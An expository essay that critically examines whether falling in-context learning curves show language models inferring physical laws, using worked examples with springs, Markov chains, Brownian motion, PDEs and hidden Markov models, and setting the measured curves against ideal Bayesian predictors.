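# In-context learning curves as evidence that language models infer physics

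## What is the argument from the learning curve?

An in-context learning curve is a plot of a language model's prediction error against the amount of data in its prompt. When the data are successive measurements of a physical system, such as the positions of a swinging pendulum, the error often falls as the prompt gets longer. Some researchers take that steady fall as a sign that the model infers the physics from the numbers. The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require examining the model's internals. But it depends on assumptions about what memory can and cannot do, which the people who use it have mostly left unstated.

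A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so a user's prompt does not change them. But models get better at a task when the prompt contains examples of it. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. *Language models are few-shot learners* made it famous. The paper introduced the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, which received its tasks purely as text, with no change to its weights.

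"In-context learning" can mean picking up a particular task from a few examples. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the term more broadly, to mean that prediction error is lower at later positions in a text than at earlier ones. Any falling curve then counts as in-context learning, whatever causes the fall, and they concede that this definition "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest". They also mention a dispute over the word "learning", since a model that improves over a prompt may be acquiring a new ability or only locating one it already has. The argument from the learning curve is an attempt to settle that dispute, for physics, from the shape of the curve.

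### From a spring to a string of digits

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, and a trajectory is the sequence of its states at successive times. One example is a mass on a frictionless spring, which pulls the mass back towards its resting position with a force proportional to the displacement x. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives the equation of motion as ẍ + ω₀²x = 0, where ẍ is the acceleration and ω₀ is the natural frequency, which depends on the stiffness of the spring and the size of the mass. If someone pulls the mass out to x₀ and lets go, its position after k time steps of length Δt is x₀ cos(kω₀Δt).

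A language model can only read this as text. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, rescale each series to lie between 1.50 and 8.50, keep three digits, and separate the values with commas. Without the decimal points, and with ω₀Δt set to 0.5, the spring becomes:

850, 807, 689, 525, 354, 220, 154, 172, 271, 426

The resting position is 500, and the next value is 599. A model that predicts 610 has an error of 11. The context length L is the number of observed time steps in the prompt, here ten. The number of tokens may be larger, because some models split a three-digit number into digits instead of encoding it as one token. The in-context learning curve plots the error against L for prompts of different lengths, such as 10, 20, 50 and 1,000 steps.

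No such curve can fall for ever, because rounding to three digits loses information and noise in the system may lose more. The lowest error that any predictor could reach is the error floor. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (Bao, Boullé and colleagues, 2025) gives models the solutions of equations for quantities that vary in space as well as time, and its plots show the floor set by rounding. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where more context no longer lowers the error, and it can occur well above the floor.

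When the spring's positions are measured from 500, each value equals c times the previous value minus the value before that, where c = 2 cos(ω₀Δt), about 1.755. The last two readings, 271 and 426, are −229 and −74 on this scale, so the next is 1.755 × (−74) + 229, or about 99, which is 599 on the original scale. For predicting the next value from these readings, c is the only number that distinguishes this spring from others.

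### The premises

A model whose training text included physics books might do well on this string because it recognises an oscillator and applies what it has stored. That is retrieval, the use of knowledge that entered the weights during training. Retrieval has to begin with identification, which is working out from the prompt which stored system or law applies. Or the model might do well through estimation, working out from the prompt quantities that were not in the weights, such as the value of c. In full, the argument goes like this:

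1. A model that relies on retrieval needs only enough of the trajectory to identify the system.
2. After identification, further points add nothing, so its error reaches a plateau.
3. A model that relies on estimation gains from every further point.
4. The measured error keeps falling, well past the context length that identification should need.
5. So the model is inferring the dynamics from the data.

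Only the fourth line contains an observation, and only half of that line is observed. A curve shows that the error keeps falling, but how much context identification should need has to be established separately. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and Liang, 2021) treats in-context learning as identification, in which the model infers which of the hidden concepts behind its training documents the examples in the prompt share. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the belief of an ideal predictor of this kind concentrates on the true task as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the mix of tasks in training. How many points are "enough" is therefore also an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models and between systems.

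The claim that further points add nothing after identification follows from the meaning of retrieval, provided that what the model retrieves is complete. For the spring it would be incomplete, because a physics book contains the law of the oscillator but not the c of this particular spring. A model that had identified the law with perfect confidence would still have to get c from the prompt.

The claim that estimation improves with every point holds only when there is something left to learn. A noise-free spring leaves very little to learn after the first three readings, which already give c = (350 + 189)/307 = 1.756. Later readings can only average away the rounding. An ideal estimator would therefore flatten out almost as early as an ideal retriever, and a long, steady fall on a clean, simple system would be hard to explain on either account. In systems with random disturbances at each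 step, such as several that Liu and colleagues tested, each new point does sharpen the estimate.

If retrieval implies a plateau and there is no plateau, it follows that the model is not relying on retrieval. But the premise about estimation is only that it would produce a falling curve, and other things might produce one too. Getting from "not retrieval" to "inference" requires a further premise, that retrieval and estimation are the only options, and nothing in the five lines supports it.

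The conclusion also claims more than it may seem to. Physical inference, in the interesting sense, means using the observed points to determine the rule that generates the trajectory, so that the model can also predict states the system has not yet visited. Someone who knows c can predict how the spring will move after being pulled half as hard. A learning curve from only one long run of the same oscillation does not test whether the model can make such predictions.

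### Five ways to predict the next point

"Retrieval" and "estimation" are too coarse to describe what the weights and the prompt each contribute, because at least five processes could produce good predictions of a trajectory.

| Process | From the weights | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of a law | The law, with its constants | Enough points to identify it, and the current state |
| Retrieval of a stored trajectory | The series of numbers itself | Enough points to find the place in the series |
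| Estimation of parameters under a retrieved law | The form of the law | Which law applies, and its constants |
| Estimation of the rule from data alone | No law for this system | The form of the rule and its constants |
| Copying | Only the ability to match and repeat | The continuation itself |

A model might retrieve the complete law for a famous system from memory. Liu and colleagues' test cases include the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, with its three constants set to 10, 28 and 8/3. Many textbooks and code examples use these values, so a model could have stored the constants along with the equations.

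It is much less plausible that the model stored the trajectories themselves. Liu and colleagues calculate that a series of a thousand three-digit values can take 10^3000 forms, while the training text of LLaMA-2, the model they used, had about 10^12 tokens. This somewhat overstates the case, because a few numbers determine the whole course of a noise-free system, and most of those 10^3000 series could never occur. The calculation is still convincing for noisy or chaotic systems with random starting points. But it doesn't rule out stored laws, since one short equation covers every trajectory a system can produce and fits on a single line of a textbook.

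Kantamneni and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) only on oscillators, using 5,000 trajectories of 65 steps each with varying frequencies, time steps and starting conditions. The networks could therefore learn the form of the law in their weights, and had to estimate only the particulars of each trajectory from the prompt. Their predictions still became more accurate with more context, even on oscillators outside the training range. These were purpose-built networks and not language models, but they show that an error which falls with context is compatible with heavy reliance on stored physics.

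The best example of estimation from data alone is one where the weights could not contain anything relevant. Liu and colleagues include systems that move among a few states with randomly drawn transition probabilities, which no textbook lists. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* comes close to this case with transformers trained for the purpose.

That 2025 paper reports a trained network's errors on systems held out from training. At the second to seventh positions in the context, they closely match those of a pseudoinverse predictor, which fits a linear map to the points seen so far. The particular map must have come from the prompt, but the expectation that some linear map would fit may well have come from training. The line between estimating parameters and estimating a rule is therefore not always sharp.

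Copying means finding an earlier stretch of the prompt that resembles the latest one and repeating what followed it. After 27 readings, the string for the spring ends in 849, 818. The closest earlier match is 850, 807, which was followed by 689, so a copier predicts 689. The true value is 708, so copying gives a fair guess without modeling the spring. A longer prompt usually contains a closer match because it has more stretches to choose from. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) report in *Context parroting* that copying reproduces the fall of error with context length on dynamical systems. Language models also have the machinery to copy. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads, which are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

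The premises cover only two rows of the table, retrieval of a complete law and estimation of the rule from data. The argument extends easily to a stored trajectory, which would behave much like a stored law, with error reaching a plateau once the model had found its place. The other two processes are a problem for the argument because they can reduce error without the model finding the law from data. Estimation under a retrieved law combines memory and inference, and its error can fall for as long as the constants remain uncertain. Copying is neither retrieval nor estimation, and its error falls too. Whether fitting constants to a remembered law counts as inferring physics is partly a matter of taste, since students do the same in laboratory courses, but it is less of an achievement than finding the law.

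### Who reasons this way

Liu and colleagues come close to concluding that language models infer physics when they refer to "governing principles" in their title, and they write that the accuracy of the learned physical rules increases with the length of the prompt. They argue mostly by showing that the model's error curves look like those of established algorithms that learn from the data they are given. They argue against the alternative that the model memorised number series. They do not claim that retrieval would level off early, or discuss the possibility that the model had already stored the law.

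In *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) find that forecasts of coupled springs and pendulums improve with longer histories, and that activity inside the model correlates with the system's energy. They suggest that the model may encode the governing dynamics, and they think pattern matching is probably not enough for such a task. They do not state the full argument from the learning curve. Their 2026 revision includes an example prompt that identifies the source of the numbers as three masses coupled by springs in one dimension. With that prompt, the model does not need to identify the type of system from the data, so any gain from a longer history must have another source. However, the masses and spring constants are still unknown, and estimating them under a law recalled from training would explain a gain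 just as well as discovering the law would.

Bao and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Liu's, interpret the curve most directly. They say the falling error reflects the model's growing ability to internalise the dynamics, and they contrast this with surface imitation of the format at very short context lengths. The three groups therefore each contrast inference with a different alternative, whether memorised series, pattern matching or imitation of format. None of them contrasts it with recalling a law from training, the alternative that the premise about early plateaus is meant to exclude.

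The closest published work to that premise is on text classification. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates task recognition, in which a model recognises a familiar task and applies what it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns a new pairing of inputs and labels. When the examples had random labels, models could rely only on recognition, and accuracy stayed largely flat as the number of examples grew. When arbitrary symbols replaced the labels, models had to learn the pairing from the prompt, and the accuracy of large models rose with more examples. These results show the same contrast between a plateau and steady improvement, but in sorting sentences into categories, where a model that has recognised the task has no quantity like a spring constant left to estimate. Pan and colleagues also caution that a model may handle the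 new labels by mapping them back to concepts from its training, so what looks like learning could be a more advanced form of recognition. The same caution applies to physics.

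## What do the measured curves look like?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues plotted learning curves for a range of physical and random systems. They used LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, a small and old model by the standards of 2026. They gave it series of about 1,000 steps, with no instructions and no hint of where the numbers came from, and repeated each experiment on ten trajectories. The 70-billion-parameter version sometimes had lower errors, but they reported no qualitative difference.

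A language model assigns probabilities to the next token at every position in a text, so one pass over one series provides nearly everything needed to plot a whole curve. A pass over 1,000 steps includes a prediction made from the first 10 steps, another made from the first 11, and so on to the end. The interval between steps is the same for every point on the curve, so only the amount of data changes.

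### From digits to errors

A language model outputs probabilities for the next digit, and Liu and colleagues turn these into a distribution over values with an algorithm they call Hierarchy-PDF. In the string for the spring, for example, the next value is 599. Suppose that after the last comma the model gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.7 and the digit 6 a probability of 0.3. Then 70% of the distribution lies between 500 and 599. If the model gives a 9 after the 5 a probability of 0.9, then 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% lies between 590 and 599, and the probabilities for the third digit divide that 63% among the ten values in that range.

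To find how the other 30% is spread, the algorithm replaces the 5 with a 6 and runs the model again. Doing this for every pair of first digits would take 100 runs per value, or 100,000 for a series of 1,000 steps. The algorithm avoids most of that work by reusing computations for text that the runs share and by splitting only the ranges that hold most of the probability.

For systems with randomness, they compare the predicted distribution q with the true one, p, which they know because they wrote the simulation. Their measure is the Bhattacharyya distance:

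D = −ln ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. For a fair coin, it is about 0.005 if the model gives heads a 60% probability and about 0.021 if the model gives heads 70%. A model that gives heads 50% would score zero even though it could not predict individual tosses, so noise in the system does not prevent a score of zero.

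In a deterministic system, the true distribution puts all its probability on one value. The Bhattacharyya distance then depends only on the probability the model assigns to exactly the right three digits, and it fluctuates sharply from step to step. The curves for these systems instead show the squared deviation, (x_true − m)², where m is the mean of the predicted distribution.

Both measures grow roughly with the square of the error, as the coin example shows. If the typical error halves whenever L doubles, the squared deviation falls to a quarter of its value. A scaling exponent of 1 for the error therefore corresponds to an exponent of 2 for the squared deviation, so we have to convert exponents from studies that use different measures before comparing them.

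### Curves that keep falling

The easiest systems to reason about are Markov chains with randomly drawn transition probabilities. The next state depends only on the current one, so a table of 16 probabilities fully describes each of the four-state chains that Liu and colleagues used. Only 12 of these are free, because each row adds up to 1. The error fell quickly as L grew. The probabilities must have come from the prompt, but finding them only requires counting which state followed which.

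The logistic map is closer to physics. It began as a model of population growth, with the rule x_{t+1} = r x_t (1 − x_t), and at r = 3.9 it is chaotic, meaning that two series that start almost together soon diverge. Liu and colleagues tested this map and also a noisy version, in which a small random disturbance shifts x_t before the rule applies. The noise matters most near the ends of the range, where the rule is steep, and least near x = 0.5, the top of the parabola, where a small shift in x_t barely changes the next value. A good predicted distribution therefore needs the right width as well as the right centre, and the model's widths did follow the true pattern. This evidence is a little weaker than the error curves, because Liu and colleagues searched for the temperature that gave the best widths and used that setting, 0.7, which sharpens the model's probabilities. The error curves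 use the unadjusted probabilities.

For the Lorenz system, the model received only one of the three variables, x. One value of x doesn't determine the next, which also depends on the other two variables, but a theorem by Floris Takens guarantees that seven recent values are enough. A predictor that already had the right function of those values would need no more than seven readings, yet the model's error kept falling far beyond that. The model was therefore still using the older data, whether to approximate that function better or to find closer matches to the current stretch.

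The model's error falls as it reads more of a Lorenz trajectory, which suggests that it is not just repeating the last value. Because the trajectory moves smoothly, repeating the last value could give a low error. But with a fixed interval between readings, that error would be about the same after 1,000 steps as after 10. Liu and colleagues do not plot this persistence forecast, but they address the concern by showing predictions for four consecutive states, which move along with the true values.

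On a plot with logarithmic axes, most of the curves are nearly straight, and Liu and colleagues fit each with a power law in which the error is proportional to L to the power −α. Ten times the context cuts the error to a tenth if α = 1, and to about a third if α = 0.5. They call this an in-context scaling law, after the power laws that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. The name may be too strong, because the curves end near 1,000 steps and so span at most three factors of ten. The same shape also has more than one possible source, and Zhang and Gilpin trace it to copying.

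The baselines help interpret the falling error. For the Markov chains, one baseline was a bigram model, which counts how often each state followed each other state. Liu and colleagues call this an unfair competitor, since its design assumes exactly the one-step memory that a Markov chain has. For the noisy logistic map, they fitted two models that predict each value from the one before. One was linear, so it could not fit the map's parabola however much data it got. The other was a neural network with three hidden layers, which they trained from scratch at every context length and which had the Gaussian form of the noise built in. At long contexts LLaMA-2 did at least as well as the neural network, which is impressive for a model trained on text. But the errors of the bigram model and the neural network also fall with more data, and neither model contains any physics.

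They could also plot the whole rule that the network had learned, by computing its prediction at every x between 0 and 1, and watch that rule approach the true parabola. They did not do this for LLaMA-2. Doing so would have meant appending values that the system had not reached, which would have made the series in the prompt incorrect. The curves therefore measure predictions only along the path that each system took. A chaotic map's path covers most of the range, so little is left untested, but much more would be left untested for a spring with one amplitude.

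In later work the group described the model's method in more modest terms than "governing principles". The conference abstract *LLMs Learn Physical Rules of Dynamical Systems* likens it to kernel density estimation, a standard technique that places a small bump of probability around each observed value and adds up the bumps. With more data the bumps can become narrower and the estimate sharper, so kernel density estimation gives a falling curve without any equation of motion.

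### Curves that flatten early

Two kinds of system did not follow this pattern. The first was Markov chains with nine or more states, for which the curves of both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter models no longer fell appreciably. A nine-state chain has 72 free probabilities, compared with 12 for a four-state chain, but the prompt still contained enough data to estimate them. Over 1,000 steps the chain visits each state about 110 times, so counting transitions would give a typical probability to within about three percentage points. The models failed to use this information. Their flat curves were not a result of retrieving a memorized transition table, because the tables were random.

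The second exception was Brownian motion, the jittery path of a particle that molecules strike from all sides. In the simulation, each position is the previous one plus a fixed drift and a random increment of fixed typical size:

X_{t+Δt} = X_t + μΔt + σ√Δt Z

Here Z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Geometric Brownian motion, a common model of stock prices, is the same except that the drift and the increments are proportional to X. The error stopped falling at around 100 steps for both processes, but kept falling for the other systems.

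Textbook knowledge of Brownian motion would not explain why the model's learning curve for it plateaus. Even if the model recalled the rule, it would still have to estimate σ from the path, and that estimate could keep improving. A good estimator has an error of about 7% in σ after 100 steps and about 2% after 1,000. Rounding does not explain the plateau either. A path of 1,000 steps without much drift covers a range of about 50 typical increments, so when that range is stretched over 700 values, one increment is about 14 units wide. Rounding may matter more for geometric Brownian motion, because the increments become tiny when X is small.

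Liu and colleagues suggest that, for Brownian motion, the model might instead attend only to recent steps and ignore older ones, which come from a region the path has left. The logistic map, the Lorenz system and the Markov chains all settle into a stable long-run distribution, so their early and late data look alike, but the variance of position in Brownian motion keeps growing in proportion to time. A model that used only the last 100 steps would stop improving at about L = 100. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits the facts at least as well as retrieval does.

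The plateau for Brownian motion also counts against the more generous readings of the other curves. The distribution of the increments stays the same throughout, so a predictor that had inferred the rule "add a random increment of fixed scale" would use all 1,000 increments to estimate σ. A predictor that works by finding similar earlier positions would get little from the old data, because the path has drifted away from those positions. The plateau looks more like the result of this second method. But the model did pick up the Gaussian shape of the increments and, for geometric Brownian motion, their growth with X, so it was doing more than matching positions.

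Even if retrieval produces a plateau, a plateau alone does not show retrieval, because a model can also stop improving when it neglects old data or when the rule has more parts than it can handle.

### More steps or smaller steps?

Bao and colleagues moved from single numbers to whole profiles. A partial differential equation describes a quantity u that varies along a line as well as in time, such as the temperature of a rod. Their main example is the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how the components of an alloy separate:

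∂u/∂t = 0.001 ∂²u/∂x² − 2(u³ − u)

The first term on the right of the equation smooths the profile, and the second pushes each point towards +1 or −1. Each run starts from a random profile and records u at 14 points. Each moment is written as 14 three-digit numbers, with a semicolon between moments. The model reads every moment except the last and predicts that one. Since each moment takes 28 tokens, 40 time steps take more than 1,000 tokens.

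They tested three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 50 random profiles each. As the number of time steps N rose from 2 to 40, the root-mean-square error fell roughly as 1/N, which corresponds to an exponent of 2 on the squared scale that Liu and colleagues used. The same trend appeared with three other equations, for heat, waves and a spreading population, and with models from Microsoft and Hugging Face.

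Bao and colleagues divide the curve into three stages using entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With N = 2 steps, the models placed commas correctly with near certainty, but the numbers they predicted bore little relation to the equation. Between 2 and 10 steps, entropy peaked and the error fell fastest. From about 10 steps on, entropy declined and the error kept falling at a steadier rate. They interpret this last stage as confident prediction of the dynamics.

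The three stages are less clear outside the main experiment. Microsoft's Phi-4 and the chat version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama were already highly uncertain at N = 2, so not every model shows the first stage. Declining entropy also doesn't imply understanding. When the models had to predict ten steps in a row from their own output, their entropy fell at each step while their errors grew.

The larger difficulty is that the design gives longer prompts an easier prediction task as well as more data. Bao and colleagues fixed the total time at 0.5 and divided it into more and more steps, so readings are 0.1 apart in a 5-step prompt and 0.0125 apart in a 40-step prompt. With more steps, the profile has less time to change before the moment the model must predict.

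A persistence forecast shows how much easier. Its error is the amount by which u changes in one step, which for short steps is about

(0.5/N) × ∂u/∂t

If u is changing at a rate of 0.4 per unit of time, the forecast is off by 0.04 with 5 steps and by 0.005 with 40. The error falls as 1/N, the same rate as the measured curve, even though the forecast uses only the last moment and involves no learning.

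Bao and colleagues also plot the errors of two classical numerical solvers as benchmarks. The solvers start from the equation, so they have nothing to learn from a history. Beyond about 10 steps, their errors fall at the same rate as those of the language models. Bao and colleagues take this match as a sign that the models use the structure of the problem in a "numerically grounded way". But the solvers improve only because the steps shrink, which could also explain why the language models improve.

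The researchers knew that trivial forecasts might do well, so they ran two checks. In the first, they compared the models with a persistence forecast, which repeats the last profile, and a cruder forecast that repeats the last number everywhere. Given enough steps, all three models beat both forecasts. The errors of the two larger models were about a tenth of those of the persistence forecast, so these models do not merely repeat the last profile. On fine spatial grids, however, the smallest model did worse than the persistence forecast.

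The check does not settle why the error falls with N. Dividing the model's error by the persistence error is more useful for that, because it removes most of the effect of the shrinking steps. This ratio starts high, since the models beat the persistence forecast only once they have seen enough context, and then drops to about a tenth. If both errors fall as 1/N from there on, the ratio stays constant. By this measure, the models learned something substantial from the first ten or so steps, but the long decline afterwards, which looks most like a scaling law, could come entirely from the shrinking step size.

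Rounding complicates this somewhat. With 40 steps, u changes by less than about 0.01 between moments, which is only a few units on the three-digit scale. Keeping the error at a tenth of such a small change may require more data, so the model could be learning somewhat even if the ratio stays constant. An experiment with a fixed step size that varied only the number of earlier moments would separate the two effects.

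In the second check, the models saw 31 moments over a longer total time and then predicted 15 more, feeding each prediction back in as input. They did much better than a persistence forecast and a linear model fitted to the same 31 moments, although a linear model can't represent the cubic term in the Allen–Cahn equation. This is a harder test of accuracy, but it uses a single context length, so it doesn't show how the error depends on L.

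Bao and colleagues also report that, for a rod with insulated ends, the largest model's forecasts kept the total heat nearly constant, as the physics requires, and did so better than solvers on the same coarse grid. They take this as evidence that the model has learned a conservation law. But a persistence forecast, which repeats the last profile, would do at least as well because it leaves the total heat unchanged. The result is therefore informative only together with the evidence that the model's profiles change correctly.

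### Curves with a known optimum

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem where the models' predictions can be compared with the best possible prediction at each context length. The experiments above don't show how close the models came to that best prediction. In a hidden Markov model, the system switches among hidden states, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. For example, a machine might switch between a good mode and a faulty one that produces defective parts more often. An observer sees the parts but not the mode.

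They built 234 such systems, with between 2 and 64 states, and drew 4,096 sequences from each. The parameters were again new. Without further training, Qwen and Llama models predicted the next symbol after 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 2,048 observations. For comparison, they used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states. They gave it the true probabilities, so it had no parameters to estimate.

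In most settings, accuracy rose with L and then levelled off close to Viterbi's. Dai and colleagues count a model as having converged when its accuracy is within 0.025 of Viterbi's and at least 95% of it. Accuracy levelled off because the model had learned almost all it could from the prompt and its error had reached the floor, not because of retrieval.

How soon that happens depends on how random the system is and how long its memory is. When the transitions or the symbols are almost completely random, even the yardstick barely beats chance, and the curve is flat because there is almost nothing to predict. Memory length is measured by a number λ₂ between 0 and 1. The influence of the starting state shrinks by about this factor at each step, so it halves in one step when λ₂ = 0.5 and in 69 steps when λ₂ = 0.99. Convergence took considerably longer for systems with long memories. The number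 of states made no difference to the speed of learning when the relative randomness was the same. This casts some doubt on a hard limit at nine states, which may have had more to do with LLaMA-2 or with the randomness of those particular chains.

The most awkward result for the argument is the curve for the Viterbi algorithm, which served as the benchmark. With eight states and λ₂ = 0.99, the algorithm needed 512 observations to reach its best accuracy, although it had every parameter from the start. It kept improving because more observations helped to locate the current hidden state. A language model that had retrieved the complete rule, including its constants, would improve for the same reason. So error can fall for hundreds of steps even with perfect knowledge of the system, if the system has a hidden state with a long memory.

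Dai and colleagues recommend that scientists use the curve to test their data. If a model's accuracy on a sequence steadily improves and then saturates, the sequence probably has structure that can be learned. They tried this on the choices of seven laboratory mice. Accuracy rose with context and reached 86.2% after more than 1,000 trials, compared with 82.2% for a model that neuroscientists had designed for the task. More context barely helped with data from rats that had to track shifting rewards. This use of the curve is much safer than treating it as evidence that a model infers physics, because it requires only that the model found some regularity, by whatever means.

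### Newer models

More context almost always helped in the 2025 experiments, which stopped at 2,048 observations, but a follow-up from the same group found that it can also hurt. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models with up to 8 billion parameters on 75 hidden Markov models with four states each, and extended the context to 4,096 observations. The Qwen models again approached the optimum steadily. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did too, until its performance dropped sharply at 4,096. The OLMo 2 models improved at first but got markedly worse from about 1,024 observations on, so their error curves were U-shaped. The hidden Markov models didn't change at these lengths, so the decline must come from the language models.

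The start of a curve can also mislead. In the simplest setting, the sequence was one letter repeated, and most models failed to keep predicting it. Dai and colleagues attribute this to training on ordinary text, and the 2025 paper offers a more specific guess, that developers often filter such repetitions out of the training data. When a sequence begins with a long run of one letter, part of the early fall in error may therefore come from the model overcoming a tendency from training rather than learning about the system.

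In 2025, Dai and colleagues reported that language models outperformed the Baum–Welch algorithm, the classical way to estimate the parameters of a hidden Markov model from data. But in the 2026 experiments, with smaller systems and ten fresh starts for each fit, Baum–Welch reached high accuracy from very short contexts, where the language models were still poor. Baum–Welch had the advantage of being given the number of hidden states. Dai and colleagues infer that the language models do not explicitly estimate the parameters, because explicit estimation gives good predictions early and the models improve only gradually. This is nearly the reverse of the argument from the learning curve. Methods that predict from the last few symbols, using what followed similar groups of symbols earlier in the sequence, had curves much more like those of the language models, though they did not match in every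 setting.

A task without trajectories gives stronger support to the inference reading. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters pairs of inputs and outputs from unfamiliar functions and asked for the output at a new input. The errors were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression, a strong statistical method for fitting smooth functions. They were well below those of a method that repeats the output of the nearest earlier input, which is this task's counterpart of simple copying. The models were therefore doing something better than copying, but they might still have been blending the outputs of several neighbours, as Gaussian process regression does in effect. Performance improved appreciably from 8 to 14 billion parameters, but not significantly from 14 to 32 billion.

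All the curves for trajectories and hidden Markov models come from fairly small models with public weights, and they measure immediate next-token predictions. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could behave quite differently. Given the string for the spring, such a model could work out c in its intermediate steps, and its error would then drop almost at once and stay flat. Under the original argument, that curve would count as a sign of retrieval.

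## How fast should error fall if the model is inferring?

To interpret a model's error curve, we need to compare it with an ideal predictor's curve on the same data, because error can stay flat when the model has already worked everything out and can fall even when the model learns slowly. An ideal predictor gives every candidate rule a starting weight and multiplies that weight by the probability the rule assigned to each new reading. It then predicts with the weighted average of the rules' predictions.

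Log loss is the most convenient measure for this comparison. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome. A predictor that gave the outcome 50% loses 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one that gave it 90% loses 0.11. Excess log loss is the loss above that of a predictor that uses the true rule with the correct values of all its constants. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define a learning curve as the fall in this excess as the record gets longer. They calculated its shape well before large language models existed.

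### Identifying a stored system

Suppose a model's weights hold K complete systems, constants included, and the trajectory comes from one of them. On average, each new reading is more probable under the true system than under a wrong one. The evidence per step, D, is the average logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities. After L steps, the posterior probability of a wrong system has shrunk to about e^(−LD) times that of the true one.

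If all candidates start out equally likely and D is the same for every wrong one, the odds against the truth are (K − 1)e^(−LD). Doubt is down to 1% when these odds reach 1 to 99, which happens at

L = ln(99(K − 1)) / D

For K = 1,000 the logarithm is 11.5, so identification takes about 12 steps at D = 1 and 115 at D = 0.1.

| Stored systems | Steps at D = 1 | Steps at D = 0.1 | Steps at D = 0.01 |
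|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 68 | 680 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 115 | 1,150 |
| 1,000,000 | 18 | 184 | 1,840 |

How fast error should fall depends heavily on how similar the candidates are and hardly at all on the size of the memory. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives only 0.02 nats of evidence per toss against a fair coin, so an ideal predictor choosing between those two would need about 230 tosses to reach 99% confidence. By contrast, a single reading can rule out a noise-free candidate whose equation could not have produced it. "Early" could therefore mean a handful of steps for a noise-free pendulum and hundreds for two noisy systems that differ slightly.

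The shape of the curve is more distinctive than the number of steps it spans. At D = 0.1, the doubt is 1% after 115 steps and about one in ten million after 230. A power law with an exponent of 1 would only halve the error between those two points. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, while the error under ideal identification falls more and more steeply.

If the true system is not in memory, the weight moves to the closest stored system. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the model has stored only coins with 50% and 75%. The model settles on the fair coin, and its excess loss flattens at 0.02 nats per toss, well above the error floor, however many tosses follow.

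Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula for measured curves. They count examples, n, instead of time steps. If task m has starting weight ρ_m and gives each example the probability P_m, the predicted probability of the next example is

Σ ρ_m P_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m P_m^n

The derivation treats all the examples as identical. To fit real curves, the number of examples, n, is multiplied by an efficiency coefficient estimated from those curves. A coefficient of 0.1 would mean that the model needs ten times as many examples as an ideal predictor.

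They first tested the formula on small transformers trained on sequences from five hidden Markov models, so the main task was to identify which of the five had produced the prompt. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with a typical error of 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for a power law. The two did about equally well when fitted to whole curves.

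Arora and colleagues tested the formulas on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant, and the tasks were multiple-choice questions and similar tests, not trajectories. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. But a formula for pure identification fitted real learning curves about as well as a power law did, so a smooth decline in error over a limited range doesn't rule out identification.

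*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) loosens the formula further by letting the evidence from N examples grow as N^(1−α) instead of N. If the first step provides 1 nat of evidence and α is 0.5, reaching 11.5 nats takes about 132 steps instead of 12. An ideal predictor would have no reason to discount evidence in this way. The paper makes the adjustment because measured log probabilities follow power laws, so the adjustment can't explain why they do. But it can describe a model that retrieves slowly, a possibility missing from the original argument.

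### Estimating unknown constants

The benchmark for estimation is easiest to derive for a coin with an unknown probability p of heads. After L tosses, the share of heads misses p by an amount whose average square is p(1 − p)/L. A miss of size δ costs about δ²/(2p(1 − p)) nats on the next toss. Multiplying the two cancels p and leaves an average excess of 1/(2L). Each further unknown constant adds the same amount, so with d of them the excess is about

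d / (2L)

Bialek and colleagues show that this result holds for a wide class of problems and, for long records, does not depend on the starting weights. Morawski, Després and Rehm (2025), in *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*, extend it to sequences whose successive values depend on each other. They also prove that when the rule is known, with no unknown constants, and the next state depends only on the last m states, an ideal predictor gains nothing from seeing more than m steps. Together these results make precise the contrast between an early plateau and steady improvement, but only for ideal predictors.

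For the four-state Markov chains that Liu and colleagues used, d = 12, so the excess is about 6/L, or 0.06 nats at L = 100 and 0.006 at L = 1,000. Adding up the excess state by state gives the same figure. A state that the chain occupies a fraction f of the time has three free probabilities and about fL visits, so the excess at each visit is 3/(2fL). Only a fraction f of the steps start there, so the state contributes 3/(2L) however rare it is, and the four states together contribute 6/L.

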